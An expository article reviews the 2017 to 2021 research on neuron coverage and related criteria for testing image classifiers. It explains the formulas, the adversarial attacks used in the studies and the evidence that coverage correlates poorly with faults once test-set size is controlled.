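# Neuron coverage and fault detection in image classifiers: what the studies of 2019 to 2021 found, and what applies to language models

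## What neuron coverage counts and why it was expected to find faults

Neuron coverage measures how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a neural network. A network consists of many small computing units called neurons, and neuron coverage is the share of them whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as a counterpart to code coverage, which software engineers use to measure how much of a program their tests have run. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) added five finer-grained variants.

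Both groups expected a test set with higher coverage to expose more of a network's errors. Researchers who checked this between 2019 and 2021, mostly on image classifiers, found correlations that were weak, absent or inconsistent between experiments. Their classifiers are small by today's standards, and the numbers are now of historical interest. But anyone who tests a language model still has to judge when the testing has been thorough enough.

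A misclassification is a wrong label for one input, while a fault is an underlying weakness of the model that can cause many misclassifications. Most of the papers count misclassifications and call each one a defect, an error or a bug. Pei and colleagues themselves recognized that this is a problem, because tiny changes to one failing image produce any number of further failing images with the same root cause.

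### Code coverage and fuzzing

Code coverage is the percentage of a program that its tests exercise. Statement coverage counts statements, edge coverage counts possible jumps between blocks of code, and path coverage counts complete routes through the program. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes statement coverage as the simplest and weakest of these and path coverage as one of the most resource-intensive and most powerful.

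A test cannot expose a bug in code that it never runs. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a program that misbehaves only when its input is the number 0xdeadbeef. If the inputs are 32-bit numbers, each random test has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the bug, and every test that misses it will pass. A coverage report would show a branch that no test has entered, which is a good hint about where to look next.

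Full coverage does not guarantee that a program is correct. A line that divides x by y can run without trouble in a thousand tests and still crash the first time y is zero. Even so, some safety standards require full coverage. Ma and colleagues cite a European space standard that requires 100% statement coverage for two critical levels of software.

Coverage can also guide the search for new tests. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of mutated inputs and looks for crashes, which are evidence of bugs. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts from a few seed inputs, alters one at random, runs the program on it and checks which code ran. If the altered input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it to mutate further. Otherwise, it usually discards the input.

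DeepHunter, a later tool that Yan and colleagues describe, applies the same loop to image classifiers. It changes an image's contrast, brightness, blur or noise, or shifts, scales, shears or rotates the image. It discards any altered image that differs too much from the original, and uses neuron coverage and its variants as feedback.

Software engineers disagree about how well code coverage itself predicts the discovery of bugs, so the analogy started from an unsettled premise. Yan and colleagues treat the link between code coverage and software quality as largely established by experiment. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead cites research that found code coverage may not correlate with defect detection.

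### Neurons, activations and the formula for neuron coverage

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Studies of neuron coverage often use three collections of labelled images. MNIST has small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has small colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes.

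The classifier's neurons form layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function. A common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that image. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the classifier labels most of the training images correctly.

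This is why ordinary code coverage is no help. The Python code that runs a network does much the same thing for every image, while the behaviour worth testing depends on the weights. Neuron coverage (NC) therefore counts neurons in place of lines of code. Write N for the set of neurons, T for the test set, φ(x, n) for the activation of neuron n on input x, and t for the threshold. Then

$$NC(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \exists x\in T,\ \phi(x,n)>t\}|}{|N|}$$

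The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so a neuron counts if it exceeds the threshold on at least one input. Pei and colleagues' original formula has ∀, "for all", instead, and Harel-Canada and colleagues reprint it that way. Taken literally, this would count only neurons that exceed the threshold on every input, so adding inputs to a test set could lower coverage but never raise it. The ∀ is a slip of notation, since Pei and colleagues state in describing their experiments that a neuron counts if its output exceeds the threshold for at least one input. Yan and colleagues define an activated neuron in the same way.

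Coverage depends a good deal on the choice of t. Harel-Canada and colleagues give a toy network with five hidden neurons and one output neuron, whose coverage falls from 4/6 at a threshold of 0 to 1/6 at 0.75. There was no agreed way to choose t, so they tested four values used in earlier papers, from 0 to 0.75.

Pei and colleagues also rescaled activations in networks whose layers produce values in different ranges. For each input, they subtracted the layer's lowest activation and divided by the difference between its highest and lowest, so that every layer's values run from 0 to 1. A neuron's scaled value therefore also depends on the highest and lowest activations in its layer for the same image.

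### How researchers make a classifier fail

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. The attack success rate is the share of these changed inputs that the model gets wrong, and robustness is how well a model keeps its correct answers under small changes. Most of the studies of neuron coverage use adversarial examples as their source of failures.

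An attacker can use a network's gradients to find changes to an image that make the network mislabel it. The loss is high when the network assigns a low probability to the right label. The gradient of the loss has one entry per pixel value, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel value once, by the same small amount, in the direction that increases the loss. A shift too small to see changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph.

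Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step many times with smaller shifts. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, one step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

Here the superscript t is the step number, not the coverage threshold. L is the loss, θ is the weights, y is the correct label, α is the step size, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance "no pixel may move by more than ε". If a step takes the image outside that limit, the operator Π moves it back inside. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit.

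Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This led them to conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

The other attack that recurs is CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, who introduced it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). CW looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the network mislabel it, whereas PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. CW minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stays high while the network still gives the original label. A defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. CW then succeeded against it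 on 100% of images, which showed that the low rate had reflected weak attacks.

Harel-Canada and colleagues compare the use of such attacks in testing to fuzzing. The comparison is fair but limited, because PGD and CW both use the loss to guide their search, not coverage.

Red-teaming is the broader term for deliberately searching for inputs that make a model behave badly. Running PGD against a digit classifier is red-teaming in a narrow sense, and the tester can usually identify a failure by comparing the classifier's output with the label. With a language model, the inputs are prompts and the bad behaviour may be giving dangerous instructions or leaking a secret, so testers first have to decide what counts as a failure.

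### The DeepGauge criteria

A coverage criterion is any rule that uses the activations from a test set to score how much of the network was exercised. NC is coarse because it records only whether each neuron ever exceeded a fixed threshold. Ma and colleagues wanted criteria that account for how each neuron normally behaves, so they ran the training data through the network and recorded every neuron's lowest and highest activations, low_n and high_n. They call the range between these two values the major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region.

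K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections, written S₁ to S_k with the neuron's name above, and counts the sections that the test set reaches:

$$KMNC(T,k)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}|\{i:\ \exists x\in T,\ \phi(x,n)\in S_i^n\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

One image can reach at most one section per neuron, so it scores at most 1/k. Ma and colleagues set k to 1,000 and 10,000.

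Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) deal with the corner cases. Let U be the set of neurons that some test input drives above high_n, and L the set that some test input drives below low_n. Then

$$NBC(T)=\frac{|U|+|L|}{2\,|N|},\qquad SNAC(T)=\frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

The remaining two criteria compare neurons within a layer. Let top_k(x, l) be the k most active neurons of layer l on input x. Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of all neurons that have ever been among the top k in their layer:

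$$TKNC(T,k)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{x\in T}\bigcup_{l}\operatorname{top}_k(x,l)\right|}{|N|}$$

Top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) takes the top k of every layer together as one pattern and counts how many different patterns the test set produces:

$$TKNP(T,k)=|\{(\operatorname{top}_k(x,1),\dots,\operatorname{top}_k(x,l_{max})):\ x\in T\}|$$

where l_max is the number of the last layer. TKNP is a plain count, so it has no upper limit of 100%. In a deep network almost every image has a pattern of its own: on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with 176 layers by Ma and colleagues' count, 5,000 test images gave 4,999 patterns even with k = 1.

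Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed surprise coverage in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. An input's surprise is how far its activations lie from those of the training data. They divide the range of surprise values, up to a fixed limit, into equal buckets and report the share of buckets that the test set reaches. Without the limit, images unrelated to the task would also count toward coverage.

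### A worked example

Take one layer of four neurons, each with a training range from 0 to 1, and a test set of two images.

| Neuron | Image A | Image B | Above 0.5 at least once | Halves of the training range reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | yes | both |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | yes | both |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no | lower |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | yes | lower |

With unscaled activations and t = 0.5, three of the four neurons pass the threshold on one of the two images, so NC is 3/4. With "for all" in the formula, NC would be 0, because no neuron passes on both. KMNC with two sections per neuron has eight sections in total. The images reach both sections of neurons 1 and 2 and one section each of neurons 3 and 4, so KMNC is 6/8. The value of 1.2 on neuron 4 doesn't count toward KMNC because it lies outside the training range.

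The same 1.2 is the only corner case in the table. NBC counts four upper and four lower regions, so it is 1/8. SNAC counts only the upper four, so it is 1/4. The most active neuron is number 1 on image A and number 4 on image B, so TKNC with k = 1 is 2/4. These are two different patterns, so TKNP is 2.

Rescaling the activations can change NC even when the network and the images stay the same. If the tester rescales each image's activations as Pei and colleagues did, neuron 2 drops from 0.8 to 0.67 on image B, because neuron 4 is so active there. NC does not change at t = 0.5, but at t = 0.75 it falls from 3/4 to 2/4.

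These six scores don't show whether the network misclassified either image, because none of the formulas uses the correct label. Only experiments can show whether coverage is linked to faults.

### Reading a rank correlation

The usual experiment is to build many test sets, measure the coverage and number of failures of each, and check whether the two are correlated. A rank correlation compares the order of the test sets by coverage with their order by number of failures. It is +1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if knowing the coverage of two test sets doesn't help predict which has more failures.

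Suppose four test sets of equal size have coverage of 50, 55, 60 and 65%, and attack success rates of 20, 30, 25 and 40%. The two orderings agree except that the middle pair has changed places. Kendall's coefficient takes all six pairs of test sets, subtracts the one pair in the wrong order from the five in the right order, and divides by six, which gives 0.67. Spearman's coefficient works from the differences in rank. With d for the difference between a test set's two ranks and m for the number of test sets, it is

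$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\cdot 2}{4\cdot 15}=0.8$$

Both numbers would be poor evidence, although they look high. Of the 24 ways to order four test sets, four give a Spearman coefficient of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences, so the coefficient could be the same even if the success rates ranged only from 20.1 to 20.4%. It also cannot show that coverage caused the failures, since another factor may have raised both.

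### The case for coverage in DeepXplore

Pei and colleagues based their argument on a comparison between the 0xdeadbeef program and a small example network. The network sorts images into cars and faces, with neurons that respond to features such as wheels, noses and the colour red. Faces with red noses are rare, so if the network mistakes a red nose for a car, a randomly chosen test set will almost never show it, just as random numbers almost never hit the one bad input. A tester who looks for images that activate neurons no test has yet activated has a better chance of finding the mistake. Pei and colleagues add in a footnote that real neurons do not always correspond to one recognisable thing.

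Ma and colleagues give a more general version of the argument. A coverage criterion divides the possible inputs into regions that put the network into different internal states. For a fixed number of tests, spreading them over many regions gives a better chance of finding different faults than taking them all from one region. This argument holds even if individual neurons don't stand for features we can name, but it assumes that faults are spread out in the same way as the regions.

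DeepXplore itself is a tool for generating tests, and it needs no human labels. It takes several networks trained for the same task, say three digit classifiers, and a seed image on which they all agree. It picks one of the networks and changes the image step by step so that this network loses confidence in the shared answer while the others keep theirs. At the same time it pushes up one neuron that no test has yet activated. In symbols, it changes the image x so as to raise

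$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to the shared class c, j is the chosen network, f_n is the activation of the neuron in question, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Further rules keep the image plausible. The tool may make the whole picture lighter or darker, cover one rectangle, or add small black specks like dirt on a lens.

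Pei and colleagues tried this on fifteen networks for five tasks, including digit recognition, steering a car and detecting malware. From 2,000 seeds per network, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the networks disagreed. They treated disagreement as a sign of error, reasoning that if one network differs from the rest, at least one of them must be wrong. In one driving example, slightly darkening the picture of a road made a network steer right, into the guardrail, instead of left.

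These results show that the tool works, but they do not by themselves show that coverage helps, because the tool searched for disagreement and coverage together. Pei and colleagues wrote that high coverage alone may not reveal many errors. They included coverage to make the errors diverse, and ran several experiments to support this choice.

One experiment compared neuron coverage with code coverage, defined as the share of lines run in the Python code for training and testing, using ten random test inputs for each of the fifteen networks. Code coverage was 100% every time. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 never exceeded 34%, and was 1.5% or less on the three ImageNet classifiers. On the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images, the three digit classifiers reached 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6%. Code coverage is therefore useless for distinguishing between test sets, while neuron coverage can differ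 between them. The comparison could not show whether those differences are related to errors.

In another experiment, Pei and colleagues tested whether neurons reflect what the network is doing. They took 100 pairs of MNIST images with the same digit and 100 pairs with different digits, and counted the neurons that both images in a pair activated in LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, pairs with the same digit had 74.2 of these in common, compared with 45.9 for pairs with different digits. This is decent evidence that activations carry information about the class, but it is far from enough to show that neurons the tests don't activate hide faults.

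In the most relevant experiment, Pei and colleagues generated inputs from 2,000 MNIST seeds with the coverage term off (λ₂ = 0) and on (λ₂ = 1), and ran this comparison three times. Turning the term on raised NC by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The summed pixel difference between the generated images and their seeds rose from 237.9 to 283.3 in the first run, from 194.6 to 253.2 in the second and from 170.8 to 182.7 in the third. In the same three runs, the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658.

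Pei and colleagues saw this as a good trade-off, with more variety and fewer repeats of the same root cause. They may be right, but they did not count root causes. They measured distance from the seed, which is how much an image has changed, and a heavily darkened digit can fail for the same reason as a slightly darkened one. Even in this first paper on the subject, searching for coverage reduced the number of failures found.

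The DeepXplore paper also compared DeepXplore's inputs with random test images and adversarial examples, using sets 1% as large as the original test set. DeepXplore's inputs covered on average 34.4% more neurons than the random images and 33.2% more than the adversarial examples. This was expected, since DeepXplore was the only one of the three methods that searched for coverage.

The most practical result was that retraining on DeepXplore's images improved average accuracy by 1 to 3% more than retraining on adversarial or randomly selected images. Pei and colleagues trained three digit classifiers (LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5) on the 60,000 MNIST training images, then added 100 new images of one kind and trained for five more passes through the data. The networks labelled DeepXplore's images by majority vote.

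If that holds, a tester gets tests and repairs from one tool without paying for labels. The size of the gain is a little puzzling, because Pei and colleagues list these networks at 98.3 to 99.0% accuracy, which leaves less than 2 percentage points to gain. The upper figure presumably comes from harder images or from networks that started with lower accuracy. The experiment also had no comparison group of DeepXplore images made without the coverage term, so it is unclear how much of the gain was due to coverage.

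### The evidence from DeepGauge

Ma and colleagues went at the question from the other side. They took inputs already known to make networks fail and asked whether adding them raised coverage. For MNIST they measured each criterion on the 10,000 original test images, then on those images plus 10,000 adversarial ones, 20,000 in all. They did this for the three LeNets and four attacks: FGSM, CW, BIM (a repeated form of FGSM, close to PGD) and JSMA, which tends to alter few pixels. These are the results for LeNet-4, a network of 148 neurons, with k = 10,000 for KMNC and k = 1 for TKNC and TKNP:

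| Criterion | Original images | with FGSM | with BIM | with JSMA | with CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC | 39.7% | 49.7% | 50.2% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| NBC | 9.1% | 12.2% | 13.9% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| SNAC | 13.5% | 16.2% | 18.9% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| TKNC | 62.2% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| TKNP | 787 | 1,210 | 1,140 | 1,395 | 1,389 |

Nearly every figure rose. On ImageNet, where Ma and colleagues sampled 5,000 test images and added 5,000 adversarial ones, coverage on the corner-case criteria rose more steeply. Adding BIM examples raised ResNet-50's NBC from 4.1% to 11.5%. They print this as an increase of 280%, but the new value is 2.8 times the old one, which is an increase of about 180%. They concluded that adversarial examples push a network into internal states that ordinary test images don't reach, and that tests made to raise coverage on these criteria would therefore be more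 likely to find defects.

Ma and colleagues call CW arguably the most effective of the four attacks at causing errors with minimal changes, yet it barely raised coverage on the corner-case criteria. On VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier, CW raised NBC from 2.8% to 2.9%, while plain FGSM raised it to 8.7%. CW gave the highest TKNC on the same network, 68.7% against 61.5% for FGSM. Which attack looks like the better test therefore depends on the criterion, and an attack can be very effective while most neurons stay within their usual range.

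Ma and colleagues ran the same comparison on the original measure, neuron coverage (NC), with thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. NC was almost the same with and without adversarial examples, on both MNIST and ImageNet. They attributed this to two problems. Neurons differ widely in their typical activations, so a single threshold is too high for some and too low for others. NC also scales each layer separately for each image, so a value of 0.3 on one image is not comparable with 0.3 on another. Their own criteria avoid both problems by taking each neuron's range from the training data.

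By 2018, adding adversarial examples to a test set had been found to raise coverage under NC's successors, though not noticeably under NC itself. The researchers who proposed these newer criteria hoped that higher coverage would in turn lead to more failures, but they cautioned that, as in ordinary software, more coverage does not necessarily mean new defects. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) later pointed out that the test sets with adversarial examples were twice as large as those without, so their size may have contributed to the higher coverage.

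## Two other explanations for the early link between coverage and faults

When Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to their test sets, they made the sets larger and also added images designed to fool the network. Extra images raise coverage even if the network classifies them correctly, and an attack finds failures regardless of coverage. Coverage and failures could therefore have risen together even if coverage has no bearing on how many faults a test set finds.

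### Adversarial examples in every region

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) made the argument about attacks in a short conference paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, based on a preliminary exploration with two datasets. Coverage criteria divide a network's possible internal states into a very large number of small regions. Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these regions, while natural, unaltered images were very sparse.

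Natural images are so sparse because a network has far more possible combinations of neuron values than a dataset has images. LeNet-4, one of the digit classifiers that Ma and colleagues tested, has 148 neurons. If a tester records only whether each neuron is in the lower or upper half of its range, there are 2¹⁴⁸ possible combinations, or about 4 × 10⁴⁴, while MNIST has 70,000 images. An attacker isn't limited to existing images, because an attack such as CW can start from almost any image and find a failing version close by.

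This weakens the inference from coverage to faults. Suppose a tester uses an attack to create an image in a region that no test has reached, and the network fails on it. The failure is no evidence that the new region was worth visiting, because the same attack would probably have worked in a region that earlier tests had already covered.

Li and colleagues also tested natural images and found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its images that the network misclassified. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) summarises their explanation that the criteria may be too coarse for adversarial examples and too fine for natural misclassifications. A covered region can still contain any number of adversarial examples. Natural misclassifications are rare, and there are so many regions that several misclassifications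 are unlikely to fall in the same one.

Li and colleagues concluded that earlier papers had probably credited coverage with failures that the search for adversarial examples had found. This fits the result from Pei and colleagues that DeepXplore found fewer disagreements with its coverage term on than with it off.

The result on natural images is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an accurate classifier makes so few mistakes that the number in any one test set depends largely on chance. If a network mislabels 1.3% of images, random sets of 100 will contain 1.3 misclassifications on average, but many will contain none or three by chance. This noise can hide a real correlation. But the argument about attacks doesn't depend on this result.

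### Why one test per region can be enough for code

Ma and colleagues had argued that spreading tests over many regions should reveal more faults. In a second paper from the same year, *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) explain that for this to work, inputs that run the same part of a program should be homogeneous, meaning that either all of them fail or none do. One test is then enough for each part, and the tester can use the remaining tests on other parts. The tests should also be diverse, so that they reach the unusual cases where rare errors occur.

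Homogeneity is a reasonable approximation for much code, although there are exceptions, such as a line that divides x by y, which fails only when y is zero. Li and colleagues doubt that anything similar holds for neural networks.

They put the point in statistical terms. Let H be 1 if the system handles a random input correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let Z be the region that the input falls in. The law of total variance splits the uncertainty about H into two parts:

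$$\operatorname{Var}[H]=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(H\mid Z)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[H\mid Z]\big)$$

The first term is large if regions contain a mixture of successes and failures, and the second is large if failures are much more common in some regions than in others. Sampling every region in the right proportion removes only the uncertainty in the second term.

If a system fails on 10% of inputs, the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. In an ideal program, the failures fill certain regions completely and never occur outside them, so the first term is 0 and one test per region reveals every faulty region. In a network whose failures are scattered so evenly that every region has a 10% failure rate, the second term is 0, and one test per region finds no more failures on average than the same number of random tests.

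Real networks presumably lie somewhere between these extremes. Li and colleagues give two reasons to expect trouble. First, a network has no obvious counterpart to a program's branches or paths that would sort inputs into homogeneous groups. Second, any description of a network's internal state that predicts failures well is likely to have too many dimensions for a small test set to represent properly.

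Li and colleagues still found activations useful for testing. Their example is a hospital that wants to know how well a bought-in classifier reads its own patients' scans. Scans are plentiful, but a correct label may require a biopsy. Li and colleagues take the last layer before the output and divide each neuron's range into equal sections, much as KMNC does. They then choose a small sample whose spread over those sections resembles that of all the unlabelled images. In experiments with LeNet, VGG and ResNet classifiers, this method needed about half as many labelled images as random sampling to estimate accuracy equally precisely.

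So the same activations can help a tester who uses them differently. A coverage criterion gives equal credit for common and rare sections, whereas Li and colleagues want common sections to appear often in the sample. They also aim to estimate how often the network fails in use rather than to collect failures. They consider a few mistakes normal for any statistical model, and think finding one particular mistake hardly helps to debug it.

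### How test-set size raises coverage

The explanation from size needs no attack at all. Suppose that each image activates a certain neuron with probability p, independently of the other images. The chance that none of N images activates it is (1 − p) to the power N, so the chance that the test set covers it is

$$P(\text{covered})=1-(1-p)^N$$

With p = 0.05, this is 40% after 10 images and 99% after 100. The expected NC of a test set is the average of this probability over all neurons. The number of misclassifications also grows with N, so coverage and errors will correlate across small and large test sets even if they are otherwise unrelated. The last column below assumes a network that mislabels 2% of images.

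| Images in the test set | Chance of covering a neuron with p = 0.05 | Chance of covering a neuron with p = 0.001 | Expected misclassifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 2 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 20 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 200 |

Ranking these four test sets by coverage and by misclassifications would give a rank correlation of +1, even though nothing in the calculation links the neurons to the errors.

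The same formula shows roughly how test set size affects KMNC. If a neuron's activation were equally likely to fall in any of k sections, p would be 1/k for each section. With k = 10,000, a test set of 10,000 images would reach 63% of the sections, and one of 20,000 would reach 86%. Real activations bunch together, so these figures are too high. But Ma and colleagues used the same numbers of images and sections on LeNet-4, so the rise of 10 to 13 percentage points they measured is unsurprising.

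Real images aren't independent either. Pei and colleagues found that two images of the same digit activate mostly the same neurons, so a hundred more images of sevens will usually add less coverage than a hundred images of mixed digits. But under NC and the DeepGauge criteria, an extra image never lowers the score. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026) treat this property, called monotonicity, as a core principle of coverage criteria. They criticise a newer criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), for departing from it and for letting the order of the tests affect the result. Monotonicity is sensible in a measure of how much testing has been done, but it also means that researchers have to account for the size of test sets before comparing them.

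### The same problem in ordinary software

Software engineers had already met this problem with code coverage. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) noted that some earlier studies had ignored the size of the test sets. They drew random subsets of the developers' tests for five Java programs, the largest with about 724,000 lines of code. For each program, they made 1,000 test sets of each size, from 3, 10 and 30 tests up to 3,000 where the program had enough, for a total of 31,000 test sets.

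To measure effectiveness, Inozemtseva and Holmes used a tool that makes thousands of faulty copies of a program. Each copy, called a mutant, has one small change, such as a different constant or a missing method call. A test set detects a mutant if at least one test fails on it. They measured the share of all mutants that a test set detected, and the share it detected among mutants in code that it ran. They left out mutants that the developers' full set of tests missed, assuming that those changes did not affect the program's behaviour.

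When test suite size was ignored, coverage correlated strongly with the share of all mutants detected, with Kendall's coefficients from 0.79 to 0.95 across the five programs. The correlation always fell when size was held fixed. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size and the type of coverage. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero.

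The correlations were lower for mutants in code that the tests had run, and generally low when suite size was held fixed. On HSQLDB, a database program, the correlation was −0.35 even with size ignored, because the tests that ran the most code detected few of the mutants in it. Stricter forms of coverage made little difference. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can help a developer find neglected code, but that high coverage doesn't guarantee good tests.

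Some researchers dispute this way of handling size. At the same 2014 conference, Gopinath and colleagues presented a comparison of Java projects in which coverage correlated strongly with mutant detection, and adding size to their statistical model did not improve it. Gopinath and Holmes, who had each co-written one of the two opposing papers, later worked together on *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that researchers should not hold size fixed.

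One of their reasons is that developers don't set out to write exactly 1,000 tests. They test a new feature or a bug they have just fixed, and the number of tests follows from that, so random subsets of equal size are a poor model of their work. Another of the researchers' reasons is that coverage and size are so closely related that fixing one necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection. They therefore think it makes little sense to ask which of the two explains fault detection.

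Chen and colleagues also show that some correlations cannot be high. If the outcome is whether a test set finds one particular fault, its correlation with a normally distributed coverage score cannot exceed about 0.8. The limit drops to 0.58 if 90% of the test sets find the fault. In one of their examples, 23 of 6,068 available tests detect a certain bug. A random tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of those 23, which leaves very little variation for coverage to explain.

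These objections are weaker for image classifiers. A tester who must pay for every label, like the hospital in Li and colleagues' example, has a budget that limits the number of images. Test sets of images are often random samples. Studies of neuron coverage usually measure the share of misclassified images, which can take many values, so the ceiling for yes-or-no outcomes does not apply. The warning that fixing size weakens correlations still matters, because a weakened correlation could make a useful criterion look useless.

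### Holding the size fixed for neural networks

The largest attempt to separate size from coverage in neural networks has two versions. The first is Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*. The later one, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, has Ming Yan as its first author. (Shenao Yan, who led the study of coverage and model quality that defines statement and path coverage, belongs to a different group.)

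In a small pilot on LeNet-5, Ming Yan and colleagues picked 5,000 MNIST test images at random and measured a KMNC of 61.53%. Adding the other 5,000 natural images raised it to 68.77%, while adding 5,000 adversarial images made with CW instead raised it only to 65.87%. The first version of the study used ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 classifier. Natural images again raised coverage more, from 58.53% to 64.50%, compared with 63.83% for adversarial ones.

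In the pilot, plain extra images raised KMNC by more than adversarial ones did, so the increase that Ma and colleagues saw in DeepGauge is not evidence that KMNC responds to failures. The smaller increase from adversarial images makes sense for CW in particular, because it changes images so little that many neurons may respond almost as they did to the original.

For the main study, Ming Yan and colleagues used ten pairs of networks and datasets. In six pairs the network classified images, in two it steered a car, in one it recognised spoken words and in one it sorted newsgroup posts by topic. For each pair and each attack, they built 500 test sets of 800 inputs. They randomly set the share of misclassified inputs in each set, from 0 to 70%, and filled the rest with natural inputs that the network got right. Every test set for a classifier contained all the classes. They computed Spearman's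 correlation coefficient between coverage and the share of misclassified inputs.

They tested NC, four of the DeepGauge criteria (KMNC, NBC, SNAC and TKNC) and a newer criterion based on the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions. They also tested two forms of surprise coverage. The likelihood-based form measures how improbable an input's activations are, given the activations of training examples in the class that the network predicts. The distance-based form compares the input's distance to the nearest training example in that class with that example's distance to another class.

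The table gives the results for CW on the six image classifiers. The columns headed "all" are for test sets that contained every class, and those headed "tenth" are for test sets that contained only a tenth of the classes (one on MNIST, ten on CIFAR-100).

| Dataset and network | NC, all | NC, tenth | KMNC, all | KMNC, tenth | Surprise (likelihood), all | Surprise (likelihood), tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
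| MNIST, LeNet-5 | −0.05 | 0.72 | −0.94 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.08 | 0.86 | −0.82 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 0.01 | 0.94 | −0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | −0.03 | 0.63 | −0.75 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | −0.58 | 0.84 | −0.95 | −0.72 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | −0.16 | 0.67 | −0.51 | −0.53 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

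With all classes present, NC was almost uncorrelated with the share of errors on four of the six networks and clearly negatively correlated with it on VGG-16. TKNC had a moderate or stronger positive correlation in only three of the 30 combinations of network and attack. KMNC's correlation was strongly negative in most cases, so a tester who chose the test set with the highest KMNC would usually have picked one with fewer errors. Ming Yan and colleagues explain that misclassified inputs cluster in the sections near the edges of each neuron's range, so a test set with more of them reaches fewer sections.

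The fixed size is unlikely to explain these poor results. Surprise coverage reached 0.97 on the same test sets, so the design could detect a strong relationship.

The correlation of NBC and SNAC with errors depended on the attack. Across the six image classifiers, NBC's correlation ranged from −0.34 to −0.04 with CW and from 0.47 to 0.80 with FGSM. FGSM tends to change an image more than the other attacks do, so it pushes more neurons outside the range seen in training. Ming Yan and colleagues warn that some of the resulting images may be irrelevant to the task, and that the positive correlation may mean little. Their finding supports Li and colleagues' suspicion that a criterion's good score can result from the attack used.

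The two driving networks gave less consistent results. Their correlations were generally stronger, which Ming Yan and colleagues attribute to the finer measure of error, because a steering angle can be slightly or badly wrong, whereas a label is either right or wrong. But when the attack changed the lighting, NC had a correlation of −0.76 on one driving network and +0.80 on another version of the same design, so a tester could hardly rely on NC.

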